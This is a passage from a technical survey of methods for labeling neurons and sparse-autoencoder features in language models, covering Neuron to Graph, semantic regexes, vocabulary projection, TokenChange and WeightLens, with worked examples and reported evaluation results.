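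*Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) does this by experimenting on the texts that activate the neuron most. The steps below apply its method to the "stop" feature and the text "Whatever you do, don't stop now". The activations are invented, and "don't" counts as one token for simplicity.

1. *Prune the example.* Find the token with the highest activation, here "stop" at 10, and delete everything else. Then add the preceding tokens back one at a time, nearest first, until the activation reaches half its original value. "Stop" alone gives 0 and "don't stop" gives 9, so pruning ends there.
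2. *Measure each token's importance.* Replace each remaining context token with a padding token and compute $I = 1 - a_{\text{masked}}/a$. Masking "don't" takes the activation from 9 to 0, an importance of 1. A drop from 9 to 4 would give 0.56, which is below the threshold of 0.75 that Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *N2G*, a shorter account of the method, found to work well.
3. *Substitute words.* DistilBERT, a small language model that fills in blanks, proposes replacements for each important context token. The subject model then reads each new text, and the text stays in the set if the activation is at least half what it was. "Can't stop" stays and "never stop" goes.
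4. *Build the graph.* Each text becomes a path that starts at the firing token and runs backward through its context. Unimportant tokens become wildcards that match any single token. The paths go into a trie, a tree in which paths with the same beginning share nodes, and the end of each path stores the activation as a fraction of the neuron's maximum.
5. *Predict activations.* For each token of a new text, look for it among the trie's first nodes and follow the preceding tokens backward. If a path reaches its end, the prediction is the value stored there, or the highest one if several paths match. Otherwise it is 0.

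DistilBERT is a language model, but it only generates candidate inputs. The subject model's activations determine which of those inputs are used, and DistilBERT neither writes nor scores the label.

Foote and colleagues built a graph for every neuron in a six-layer model with 3,072 neurons per layer. They built each graph from ten of the neuron's twenty top-activating texts and tested it on the other ten. They counted a neuron as firing when its activation exceeded half its maximum. They compared each graph with two tables made from the same ten texts as the graph. One table stores the highest activation seen on each token, and the other also requires the five preceding tokens to match.

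| Layer | Precision: graph | Token table | 5-gram table | Recall: graph | Token table | 5-gram table | $F_1$: graph | Token table | 5-gram table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
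| 4 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

The graphs have the best $F_1$ in every layer. In layer 0 they detect nearly as many firings as the token table and produce far fewer false positives. By layer 5, well over half of their predicted firings are wrong. The 5-gram table is much more precise throughout. Foote and colleagues take this as a sign that the graphs still omit some relevant context.

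The recall of the 5-gram table doubles with depth, which is odd for a method that requires an exact match of six tokens. Foote and colleagues suggest that neurons in later layers depend on longer context. Recall may also rise because the strongest examples for these neurons contain more boilerplate, since exact repeats across separate documents are otherwise uncommon. One of their layer 3 graphs covers software licenses, which contain a lot of boilerplate.

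These figures probably overstate how well the method works. The test texts are top-activating, so they contain fewer lookalikes than ordinary text would, and the test ignores weaker activations. The model also uses SoLU, an activation function designed to discourage polysemantic neurons. The token table is an intentionally generous baseline because it stores each token's maximum activation. For the "stop" feature, it would predict firing on every "stop". A table of averages would predict a tenth of the maximum, which is below the firing threshold, so it would never predict firing.

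The method isn't especially fast either. Building all 18,432 graphs took about 48 hours on one Tesla T4, a modest graphics card, or roughly nine seconds each. The one-shot LLM label mentioned earlier took 7.4 seconds, though the hardware and the models differ. The extra structure does let software search and compare the labels. Foote and colleagues could look up the neuron that fires on "everyone" after "except". They also found 60 pairs of neurons whose graphs overlapped by more than 90% in both firing tokens and context tokens, including a pair in layers 1 and 4 with identical graphs.

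### Scoring sparse autoencoders with patterns

Gao and colleagues changed the method in several ways when they used it to score SAE features. They started from up to 16 random nonzero activations of the feature, whereas Foote and colleagues used only top-activating texts. For each one, they found the shortest ending of the text that kept at least half the activation. They then tested whether padding could replace each remaining token, and put a wildcard in the pattern where it could. They also added a padding token at the start to see whether the feature depended on absolute position. They measured recall on another 16 activations.

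The method works much better on the first of the two example features described earlier (precision 0.97) than on the second (precision 0.06). The first fires in text about pranks and puns, and a pattern built on pieces of "prank" covers about half of its firings. The second fires on digits inside timestamps, usernames and web addresses. Any particular run of digits is rare, so patterns copied from 16 examples match little new text, and most of their matches are wrong. With only 16 test activations, a recall of 0.56 has a standard error of about 0.12, so the scores are better for comparing whole SAEs than for judging single features.

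In those comparisons, SAEs with more features and fewer active at once were the easiest to describe. Gao and colleagues also compared ordinary ReLU autoencoders with their TopK design, which keeps only the $k$ strongest features on each token. TopK features had more than 1.5 times the recall of ReLU features and at least 0.9 times the precision. Gao and colleagues interpreted this as evidence that TopK removes spurious weak activations.

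A score based on token patterns favors features that token patterns can describe, whether or not anyone needs those features. Gao and colleagues found that letting more features be active at once worsened the pattern scores but improved two other measures: how well single features recover known concepts and how narrowly each feature affects the output. Similarly, SAEs on later layers of GPT-2 small had worse pattern scores than those on earlier layers but did better on the other two measures.

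Their second test replaces the features with their labels. The patterns predict a value $s$ for each feature on each token, and a constant $c$ rescales it to fit the true activation $a$ as closely as possible. Minimizing $\mathbb{E}[(a - cs)^2]$ gives

$$c = \frac{\mathbb{E}[sa]}{\mathbb{E}[s^2]}.$$

If the pattern for the "stop" feature were just "stop", with a stored value of 10, then $c$ would be $10{,}000/100{,}000 = 0.1$. The rescaled prediction would be 1 on every "stop", the same as the lookup table's. An imprecise pattern therefore predicts only a weak activation where the feature is active. The decoder turns the rescaled values into a residual stream vector, which replaces the real one, and the model's resulting loss measures how much the labels missed.

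This test penalizes both false alarms and misses, and gives misses more weight for features that fire often. By this measure, the patterns accounted for more of GPT-2 small than bigrams do. Bigrams predict the next token from the current one alone, which is a low bar for a language model. Bills and colleagues had proposed a similar replacement for single neurons, but Atkinson and Feucht say it takes too much compute for routine use. Gao and colleagues say their patterns are "only able to capture very simple patterns" and want a richer language that still takes little compute to run.

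### Tests against word lists, parts of speech and position

Patterns built from examples can only contain tokens that appeared in those examples or that a helper model suggested. Another approach is to write many candidate labels in advance and check which one fits. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, wrote several hundred automated tests to do this. Some check the token itself, such as whether it contains a digit or is all capitals. Others use grammatical tags, such as parts of speech, from the software library spaCy.

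Each test splits the tokens of a corpus into those that pass ($y=1$) and those that don't ($y=0$). If $\beta$ is the share that pass, the test's score is the reduction in variance,

$$1 - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\text{Var}(a \mid y=0) + \beta\,\text{Var}(a \mid y=1)}{\text{Var}(a)}.$$

For the test "the token is *stop*", this again gives 0.10. A lookup table puts each token in its own class, and a word list merges those classes into two, which can only lose information. No word list can therefore score higher than the table's $R^2$ for the same feature. If the table explains 10% of the variance, there is no point in trying further lists. A part-of-speech test can exceed this limit because a tagger uses context to distinguish "stop" the noun from "stop" the verb.

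Gurnee and colleagues sorted neurons into families, some of which simple tests describe well. One family responds mainly to a single letter standing alone and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it. Another neuron fires almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma. A lookup table indexed by the current token would describe that neuron badly, because its top entries would be words that often follow commas, perhaps "which", "but" and "and", and a reader would label the neuron as a detector of connectives. The same table indexed by the previous token would show the comma. Building this second table takes very little computation once the activations are on disk.

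These successes come from a favorable selection of neurons. The families describe "universal" neurons, whose activations closely match those of some neuron in each of four other models trained from different random starting points. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium met this criterion. They fire rarely and strongly, as a neuron with one clear meaning should, while the typical neuron's activations are distributed more like a bell curve. The results show that tests that need little compute can find the right label when a simple one exists, but they give little idea of how often one does.

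Some units respond to where a token stands in the text, whatever the token is. Voita and colleagues find them by measuring the mutual information between position and firing. If $f_p$ is the share of texts in which the neuron fires at position $p$, and $f$ is its firing rate over all $T$ positions,

$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{p=1}^{T}\left[f_p \ln\frac{f_p}{f} + (1-f_p)\ln\frac{1-f_p}{1-f}\right].$$

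They used texts of 2,048 tokens from Wikipedia, mathematics problems and computer code, and kept neurons whose firing had mutual information $I > 0.05$ with token position. A neuron that always fires in the first half of a text and never in the second scores $\ln 2$, about 0.69. But a neuron that fires only on the first token scores 0.004 and is excluded, even though position completely determines when it fires. Mutual information is small for anything that rarely fires, so a threshold that suits neurons could miss many sparse features.

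The natural label for a positional neuron is a range, such as "positions 1 to 300". In the second layer of the smallest model in Meta's OPT family of language models, ten of these neurons divide up all the positions with no redundancy. Gao and colleagues found that the two densest features in SAEs for GPT-2 small were always the same positional pair. One is more active later in the text, and the other is more active earlier. They fire on 40% and 35% of tokens, so a token list for either would contain little except common words.

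### Semantic regexes

Regular expressions are the standard way to describe text patterns to a computer, but they match characters, and many features respond to meanings. Huang and colleagues, whose swapping test appeared earlier, had suggested explaining neurons in an existing formal language, such as a programming language, because English is so vague. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, developed a language between the two after surveying thousands of features by hand. It has three basic units:

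| Unit | What it matches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol | An exact string | `[:symbol color:]` matches "color" |
| Lexeme | All forms of a word | `[:lexeme color:]` also matches "colors" and "coloring" |
| Field | Anything in a category | `[:field color:]` matches "red" and "blue" |

Units can appear in sequence, as alternatives or as optional parts, and a context marker can restrict a pattern to a subject such as politics. The "stop" feature is written as `([:symbol don't:]|[:symbol can't:])[:symbol stop:]`. A politician's surname after a title can be written as `[:field political title:][:field last name:]`, but a list of tokens could not express this pattern.

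The added expressiveness brings back the need for an LLM. GPT-4o mini wrote the patterns from each feature's ten top-activating texts and also judged whether texts matched them. An ordinary text search can find symbols, and a dictionary of word forms would handle most lexemes. But deciding whether "guitarist" belongs to the field "musician" takes judgment, and so does applying a context marker. A semantic regex that contains only symbols is about as testable as a Neuron to Graph pattern, while one that contains fields is closer to a very terse sentence.

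Boggust and colleagues conclude that the patterns are as accurate as ordinary LLM-written explanations. They scored 100 features per layer from three SAEs, one for GPT-2 small and two for Gemma 2 2B, on detection, fuzzing and the four FADE measures. They then tested whether the patterns were at most 5% worse than the explanations. The test confirmed this in five of eighteen comparisons: clarity on all three SAEs, detection on one and responsiveness on another. Failing the test doesn't show that the patterns are worse, but the evidence for parity is strongest on clarity, which favors narrow labels.

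The gains in brevity and consistency are clearer. The median pattern had 41 characters, compared with 139 and 55 for the two kinds of sentence. When GPT-4o mini labeled the same feature from different random samples of its activating texts, it produced an identical pattern 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0% for the sentences. Identical wording makes duplicate features easy to find. For example, two Gemma features in different layers both received `[:symbol Advertisement:]`, while their sentence labels were "the word Advertisement" and "advertisement markers".

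The study also tested whether people can use the patterns, with 24 AI experts from the researchers' institution and 12 features. Each participant read a description and wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that shouldn't. The score was the highest activation among the three phrases minus the activation on the near miss. Patterns did at least as well as sentence descriptions on nine of the twelve features. That isn't strong evidence, since twelve coin tosses give nine or more heads 7% of the time, and all twelve features already had accurate descriptions of both kinds.

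One feature fires on variants of "expected to". Its English description added that the phrase indicates anticipation or prediction, and a participant wrongly concluded that merely mentioning the phrase wouldn't activate the feature. The pattern `[:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:]` avoided this mistake. The English description worked better for a feature that fires on days of the week within full sentences, because it prompted people to write whole sentences. The pattern `[:field days of the week:]` left out the sentence context, which nobody had noticed was a condition, so people wrote single words like "Monday" that activated the feature only slightly.

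### Where token labels hold

A token list is a complete input label when the feature fires every time a listed token occurs and never otherwise. Voita and colleagues counted neurons in OPT that come close to this, which they call "token detectors". Each has a list of at most about five tokens. The neuron must fire on at least 95% of each listed token's occurrences, and the listed tokens must account for at least 95% of its activations, so the list's precision and recall are both at least 0.95.

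The largest model studied, with 66 billion parameters, has 5,351 token detectors, which make up about 0.2% of its feed-forward neurons. Most respond to variants of one word, such as "weather" with and without a capital or a leading space. Together they cover more than 10,000 tokens, and each layer mostly detects tokens that earlier layers don't. Larger models had more token detectors, all in the first half of the network. In some layers there, more than 70% of neurons never fired on 20 million tokens, so they can't be labeled from their activations. A list of the tokens that trigger a neuron describes only its input. In more than 80% of token detectors, the output vector suppresses those same tokens.

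SAE features may suit token lists better than neurons do. Gao and colleagues measured how many tokens each feature of a GPT-2 autoencoder effectively responds to. If $p_v$ is token $v$'s share of the feature's average squared activation, the effective number of tokens is

$$m = \exp\left(-\sum_v p_v \ln p_v\right),$$

which equals $k$ for a feature that responds equally to $k$ tokens. About a quarter of the features formed a loose group that all had values below 100, while some of the others reached 1,000. A list of 100 tokens is long for a label but no trouble for a computer.

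A small $m$ doesn't guarantee that the list is a good predictor. The "stop" feature has $m = 1$, the lowest possible value, but its table explains only 10% of the variance. $m$ indicates how long the list has to be, while $R^2$ indicates how much depends on context. When $m$ is low, a feature with an $R^2$ near 1 needs no further explanation of its inputs, but one with a low $R^2$ needs a pattern that includes context, or a comparison between the firing and non-firing uses of the same token.

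Before anything is measured, a feature's layer is a rough guide to whether token statistics or a short pattern can label it. Foote and colleagues removed context one token at a time and found that neurons in later layers lost their activation sooner, so they depend on more distant words. Boggust and colleagues labeled 1,000 features per layer and found that patterns in later layers had more parts and used more categories. GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 neurons also got worse with depth, so these results don't settle whether an LLM should label the later layers.

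### Where they break

*Word pieces.* Models often split a long word into several tokens, and a feature that responds to the word may fire only on the last piece, so a token list shows only a fragment. One of Voita and colleagues' detectors lists "chool" among its forms of "school", which is easy to guess, but a feature for "osteomyelitis" might be listed under "itis" and look like a general detector of inflammation. Occasionally the fragment is the correct label. The feature described earlier that fires on "buffer", "buff" and "Buffy" is better explained by their shared spelling than by the LLM's explanations about protection.

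*Long-range context.* A layer 4 neuron in Foote and colleagues' model fires at the end of "category: reptiles", but it also depends on the piece "idae" earlier in the text, as in "Gekkonidae", the scientific name for geckos. The distance between the two varies. The trie stores each gap as a fixed number of wildcards, so it only matches distances that occurred in the examples it was built from. The drawing made from the trie leaves out the wildcards, which makes it cleaner but suggests that any distance would match. A reader of the drawing is therefore using a broader label than the one that was scored.

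*Relations between tokens.* Another neuron fires on many unrelated tokens, provided they belong to a sequence that has occurred before in the text, as in "ab...ab". Its graph contains only specific examples, none of which will match a new repeated phrase, so the graph is nearly useless for predicting when the neuron will fire. A person who knew what to look for could still recognize the rule from the graph's structure. Foote and colleagues found the neuron by searching for graphs where the same token appeared both as a trigger and as context. A dense repetition feature that Gao and colleagues found in GPT-2 small is even harder to label, because only its strongest activations fall on repetitive text and the rest look random.

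*Broad subjects.* Gurnee and colleagues show a neuron that is active throughout medical abstracts and inactive in other kinds of text. Its activation depends little on the current word, so a table of token statistics would have moderate entries for thousands of tokens. Keywords from whole documents describe such a neuron far better, so they complement token lists well.

Neuron to Graph often shows polysemantic neurons, which respond to several meanings, as disconnected pieces. One graph has three, for a Dutch phrase, a Swedish phrase and the English "a fun, over the top". A sentence covering all three would probably be vague, while the graph keeps them separate. But a feature for one idea expressed in three languages would also produce disconnected pieces, since the phrases share no tokens, so the pieces don't prove that a neuron has several meanings. Semantic regexes can join two meanings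 as alternatives, such as clothing and the name Ernest, but for highly entangled features Boggust and colleagues got incoherent strings of symbols, including "by", an opening bracket, "last" and "then".

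## Labels read from the model's weights

A token list can also come from a feature's weights, without a corpus. It looks like the one in a lookup table, but it usually describes the feature's effect on the output rather than what makes the feature fire. Many errors with these labels come from confusing the two.

### Vocabulary projection

A language model's last step turns the residual stream into one score per token, called a logit. Let $\mathbf{h}$ be the final residual vector and $\mathbf{u}_v$ the row of the output matrix $W_U$ for token $v$. Then

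$$\ell_v = \mathbf{u}_v \cdot \text{Norm}(\mathbf{h}), \qquad P(v) = \frac{e^{\ell_v}}{\sum_k e^{\ell_k}},$$

where Norm is the model's final rescaling step. A feature with decoder column $\mathbf{d}_i$ and activation $z_i$ contributes $z_i\mathbf{d}_i$ to $\mathbf{h}$. If no later layer reacts to this contribution, it changes the logits roughly in proportion to

$$\mathbf{w} = W_U\,\text{Norm}(\mathbf{d}_i).$$

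This calculation is called vocabulary projection, or the logit lens. The label lists the tokens with the highest entries in $\mathbf{w}$, and sometimes those with the lowest as well. The model rescales the whole residual stream, not $\mathbf{d}_i$ alone, but this mostly affects the size of the scores rather than their order.

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between logits affect them. Suppose a feature raises the logit of "week" by 2 more than that of "table". The odds of "week" against "table" then rise by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4. If "week" started with a probability of one in a million, it is still very unlikely. A top-token list therefore predicts that the listed tokens become more likely relative to the others when the feature fires. It doesn't predict that the model will output them, and it doesn't identify what made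 the feature fire.

A similar product, the token embeddings $W_E$ times the feature's encoder row, scores input tokens by how strongly their embeddings push the feature to fire. This works most directly in early layers, where the residual stream still consists mainly of the current token's embedding.

Ranking tokens by the angle between their embeddings and the feature's vector causes an odd problem. *Exploring SAE features in LLMs with definition trees and token lists* reports that the same hundred or so tokens, those nearest the average embedding, top almost every list. The post's remedy is to rank tokens by

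$$\frac{(\text{cosine distance to the feature})^p}{\text{cosine distance to the average embedding}},$$

where the lowest values come first. This produced good lists for features that respond to one word, but the best exponent $p$ differed between features, which makes the method hard to automate.

### What the distribution of scores shows

A list of ten tokens ignores the rest of the vocabulary. Bloom and Lin (2024), in *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, looked at the distribution of all the scores for SAE features in layer 8 of GPT-2 small. With $V$ tokens, mean score $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, they computed

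$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_v\left(\frac{w_v-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^3, \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_v\left(\frac{w_v-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4.$$

Skew is positive when some tokens lie far above the mean and negative when some lie far below it. Kurtosis is 3 for a bell curve and grows with outliers on either side.

Suppose a feature raises the scores of some share of the vocabulary by an equal amount and leaves the rest unchanged. If the share is 0.1%, the skew is about 32 and the kurtosis about 1,000. For 5% they are 4.1 and 18, and for half the vocabulary they are 0 and 1. If the feature instead lowers the scores of 5% of tokens, the skew is −4.1. Real scores also have a bell-shaped spread, which makes these values less extreme but doesn't change the pattern. Bloom and Lin used this pattern to sort features into four kinds.

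| Kind | Typical scores | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Local context | Low standard deviation, high kurtosis | Promotes closing brackets or quotation marks |
| Prediction | High skew, standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.07 | Promotes digits, all-capital tokens or one form of verb |
| Suppression | Negative skew, low kurtosis | Suppresses a set of tokens |
| Partition | High standard deviation, low kurtosis | Separates tokens with and without a leading space or capital |

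They did not give exact thresholds or count the features of each kind, and were unsure where suppression ends and partition begins. Still, readers can use the statistics to tell when a short list of tokens is not enough. Feature 4467 promotes tokens without a leading space, which is hard to see from ten examples but obvious once the scores are split by whether the token has that space.

Bloom and Lin name such sets automatically with enrichment analysis, a method borrowed from biology. They sort all tokens by score and keep a running sum down the list, which rises at each token in a chosen set, such as "all capitals", and falls at every other token. A large peak means the set is concentrated near the top. For feature 89, the top tokens suggested a label of two-letter capitalized tokens with a leading space, while the enrichment score suggested capitalized tokens in general. The texts where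 the feature helped the model's predictions supported the broader label.

Such labels can be no more accurate than the token sets they are based on. Tagging software had wrongly marked "Viking", "Ring" and "String" as verbs, so the most enriched feature for "-ing" verbs appeared to fail on them. Another feature scored highly for both past tenses and past participles, two sets that share many tokens.

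A simple rule can sometimes replace the library of sets. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* takes each feature's 100 most promoted and 100 most suppressed tokens, and selects the feature if at least 90% of either group begin with the same character. In layer 25 this found 114 features, some for a single letter and others for a longer beginning such as "br". The label for a *b* feature should be "the next token starts with *b*", because a bare list of b-words could also describe a feature that tracks the first letter of the *current* token, a kind found in earlier work.

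### Amplifying a feature

Vocabulary projection ignores everything that later layers do with a feature's contribution. TokenChange, a method from Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, includes it by running the model. They take 32 random prompts of 32 tokens, record the logits, and run the prompts again with the feature fixed at a high value $m$. Each token's score is its average change over all positions:

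$$\Delta_v = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell_v(z_i = m) - \ell_v\right].$$

The tokens that gain and lose the most are the evidence for the label. This method does intervene on the model, but artificially, because it activates the feature on every token of prompts where the feature would normally be inactive.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that labeling every neuron in Gemma 2 2B takes 140 times less computation with vocabulary projection than with top-activating examples, and about 400 times less with TokenChange. The second figure looks wrong, because their top-example method runs the model once over 3.2 million tokens and shares the results among all neurons, while TokenChange needs a separate run over 1,024 tokens for each neuron. A 400-fold saving would allow TokenChange about 8,000 tokens in total, enough for eight neurons. By this count, TokenChange uses less computation than top-activating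 examples up to about 3,100 features and more beyond that, so it suits a shortlist better than a whole SAE.

### Two tests against top-activating examples

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the methods on 4,160 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B, 2,560 from Llama 3.1 8B and 2,880 from GPT-2 small, along with 2,560 neurons from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The SAE features came from the residual stream and the feed-forward blocks.

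An LLM, GPT-4o mini, wrote every label. It received either the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens from vocabulary projection or the top and bottom 20 from TokenChange, and wrote a sentence from them. Its instructions were to ignore noise in the list, which a person reading the tokens would otherwise have to do. The results therefore show how much information the tokens contain, not how well people can interpret them.

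The input test was the generation test described earlier, with Gemini 1.5 Pro writing the sentences. A label passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the five activating sentences than on the five neutral ones. In the output test, the researchers amplified the feature and two random others while the model continued open-ended prompts. GPT-4o mini then had to pick which of the three features' texts matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. The table gives the percentage of labels that passed.

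| Features | Input: top examples | Input: projection | Input: TokenChange | Output: top examples | Output: projection | Output: TokenChange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, residual | 56.6 | 50.1 | 44.7 | 49.2 | 56.5 | 54.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B, feed-forward | 50.4 | 20.9 | 22.3 | 35.1 | 37.2 | 40.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, residual | 30.3 | 18.2 | 21.4 | 71.8 | 64.2 | 72.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, feed-forward | 56.4 | 20.2 | 25.4 | 49.6 | 48.2 | 53.1 |
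| GPT-2 small, residual | 44.4 | 23.7 | 25.4 | 44.1 | 42.8 | 43.4 |
| GPT-2 small, feed-forward | 39.7 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 34.0 | 38.3 | 36.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neurons | 85.6 | 71.2 | 74.0 | 36.9 | 45.8 | 43.8 |

Labels from top examples always score highest on the input test. The high scores for neurons overstate how good the labels are, because a neuron has some activation on almost any text and even a meaningless label would pass about half the time. A sparse feature often stays at zero on all ten sentences, in which case its label fails.

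Results on the output test are more mixed than the researchers report in their summary, where both output-side methods come out ahead for every model and feature type. Vocabulary projection beats top examples by 7 points on Gemma's residual features and 9 points on neurons, but it loses by nearly 8 on Llama's residual features. On GPT-2's residual features, all three methods are about equal. For feed-forward features in Gemma and GPT-2, every method scores close to chance. The researchers suggest that feed-forward layers change the residual stream gradually, which makes it hard to steer with a single feature. Projection also did worse on the output test in early layers than in later ones.

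Giving the explainer both token lists worked better than giving it either alone. On Gemma's residual features, the combined label passed the input test 53.1% of the time, 3.5 points below labels from top examples, and the output test 63.0% of the time, nearly 14 points above them. This was the most favorable case. On Gemma's feed-forward features, the same combination trailed top examples by 26 points on the input test. With top examples added to the token lists, labels for residual features passed 66.6% of input tests and 64.9% of output tests, which suggests that the two kinds of evidence are complementary.

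Six graduate students rated labels for 100 Gemma features. Their ratings followed much the same pattern, though projection did slightly worse on outputs than in the automated test. People find it hard to notice a small shift in wording across several texts.

### When the two sides disagree

The researchers also compared by hand the labels from top examples and vocabulary projection for 100 Gemma features, half from the residual stream and half from feed-forward blocks. The two labels were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, they described different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23%, the projection gave a more general version of the same concept. For the remaining 13%, the labels had no clear relation.

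The comparison included only descriptions that had passed both tests, so the 13% is not an error rate. Two unrelated labels can both be correct if one describes the feature's triggers and the other its effects. The comparison doesn't show how often a projected label would mislead someone who used it without testing it.

According to *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, a blog version of the paper, one Gemma feature's strongest triggers include "Inauguration", "Election" and "funeral", while its output tokens are "week", "weekend", "day", "month" and "year". The feature apparently connects the two by helping the model write phrases like "election year". Someone who saw only the output tokens would expect the feature to fire on text about calendars.

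### Finding triggers for "dead" features

In some Gemma SAEs, up to 29% of the features were "dead", which means they never fired on the corpus. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried to activate each of 1,850 dead features with prompts based on its output-side labels, using 150 sentences written by Gemini and 1,450 random combinations of the promoted and suppressed tokens.

At least one prompt worked for 62% of the residual features (491), but for only 9.1% of the feed-forward features (85). In 73% of these successes, a prompt consisting of the start-of-text marker and one token was enough, while the LLM-written sentences worked in 12%. One revived feature, whose projection was full of words about games and players, fired on a line about "player agency" and "branching narratives".

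For an auditor, this means that the model may still be able to use a feature that is missing from the activation records. The result is weaker as evidence for the labels, because each feature got 1,600 attempts and any activation counted as success, so some tokens might work by luck. Repeating the test with randomly chosen tokens would show how much the projections contributed.

### WeightLens

Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, went further and removed both the corpus and the explainer. Their method, WeightLens, works on transcoders. An earlier transcoder feature with decoder vector $\mathbf{d}$ affects a later one with encoder vector $\mathbf{e}$ by

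$$\text{activation of the earlier feature} \times (\mathbf{d} \cdot \mathbf{e}).$$

The dot product depends only on the weights, so it can show which features feed into which others before the model is run on any text. WeightLens starts at the first layer and moves up, processing each feature as follows.

1. *Project both vectors.* The encoder vector and the token embeddings give candidate triggers, and the decoder vector and the output matrix give promoted tokens. Only outliers count, meaning tokens more than 4 standard deviations above the mean for GPT-2 small, or 4.5 for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B.
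2. *Inherit tokens.* Find earlier features whose connection to this one is an outlier, with a threshold of 3, and add the tokens from their labels to the candidates.
3. *Test the candidates.* Run the model on each candidate token by itself and drop the token if the feature doesn't fire.
4. *Tidy the list.* Lemmatization, a standard software step, reduces forms such as "prepares" and "preparing" to "prepare".

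The promoted tokens can go into the label too, but the third step can't check them.

The test matters because scores can pass the thresholds by chance. If the scores followed a bell curve, a threshold of 4.5 would still let through about one of Gemma's 256,000 tokens. A threshold of 3 would let through about 22 of the 16,000 features in each earlier layer, and each of those features could pass on irrelevant tokens.

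Inheritance and testing both helped label a feature in layer 20 of Gemma that fires on "all". The top tokens in its own projection were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", and none of them activates it. However, it is strongly connected to a feature in layer 18 whose projection lists "All", "all" and "ALL", and it gets the right label from that feature.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues scored about 250 features per layer with FADE, against Neuronpedia's labels and MaxAct*. Averaging their results over ten layers of Gemma gives these scores:

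| Label source | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeightLens, tested tokens only | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| With promoted tokens | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| With promoted tokens, reworded by GPT-4o mini | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| Neuronpedia (LLM-written) | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| MaxAct* (LLM-written) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.04 |

A list of tested tokens has the best clarity, which is expected because the label consists of inputs already known to activate the feature. It has the lowest purity because the feature often fires on inputs that the tokens don't cover. Rewording by an LLM makes little difference. Every method scores so low on faithfulness that the metric can't distinguish between them. Golimblevskaia and colleagues attribute this to the transcoders, whose individual features rarely change the output much.

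Scores are below these averages in the middle of the network. In layer 10, clarity falls to 0.42 and purity to 0.29, while Neuronpedia's labels have a purity of 0.54.

WeightLens leaves most features unlabeled in two of the three models. It found tested tokens for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B. In Gemma and Llama the share drops in the middle layers, where many features respond only to specific contexts. LLM-written labels also tend to be poor for the features WeightLens leaves unlabeled, so an empty label is a reason to examine a feature more closely, for instance with CircuitLens, a companion method that traces which context tokens made a feature fire.

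The test can also reject the right answer. One Gemma feature in layer 3 fires on Python code that draws charts with the matplotlib library. It has a strong connection to an earlier feature for "plots" and "plotted", but those words alone don't activate the layer 3 feature, so WeightLens drops them. It keeps "receptor", which does activate the feature. The remaining label is accurate but omits the code.

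### How many features have a readable list

WeightLens tests whether single tokens activate a feature. Liu and Deng measured whether a feature's top tokens belong together, which is easier to compute. They required a projection's top ten tokens to be spelled similarly and have embeddings that point in similar directions, and the scores of its top hundred tokens to be concentrated on a few. A list such as "freezer, refrigeration, ice, chilled" passes.

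On the output side, an average of 24.0% of features passed in Gemma 2 2B, 25.6% in Gemma 2 9B and 20.8% in Llama 3.1 8B. These percentages depend heavily on the thresholds, each of which Liu and Deng set at the median for a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. In Gemma 2 2B, half of the features would pass with thresholds at the 25th percentile, and a tenth would pass with thresholds at the 75th.

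The pattern across layers is more robust. In both Gemma models, readable lists are common in the first and last layers and rarer in the middle. In Llama, almost none of the lists from the output projection are readable in the first layers, but over 50% are in the last. The input projection gives many readable lists in the first layers and almost none after the first third. Liu and Deng attribute the difference between the models to their token matrices. Gemma uses the same matrix for embedding and output, so both projections give similar results, while Llama has two separate matrices.

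This qualifies an earlier choice by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who used only the output projection because it had scored better in small trials. In one trial, labels from the output projection passed the input test for 27% of 64 Llama features, against 16% for the input projection, but the error ranges overlapped widely. An average over all layers can easily hide how well the input projection works in the early ones.

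To check their filter, Liu and Deng had Llama 3 70B judge whether the top five tokens shared a meaning. Its answers agreed closely with the filter's, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But the sample left out the hard cases, features that passed only one or two of the three requirements. They also gave the model only the tokens, so it could confirm that a list was coherent but not that it was correct.

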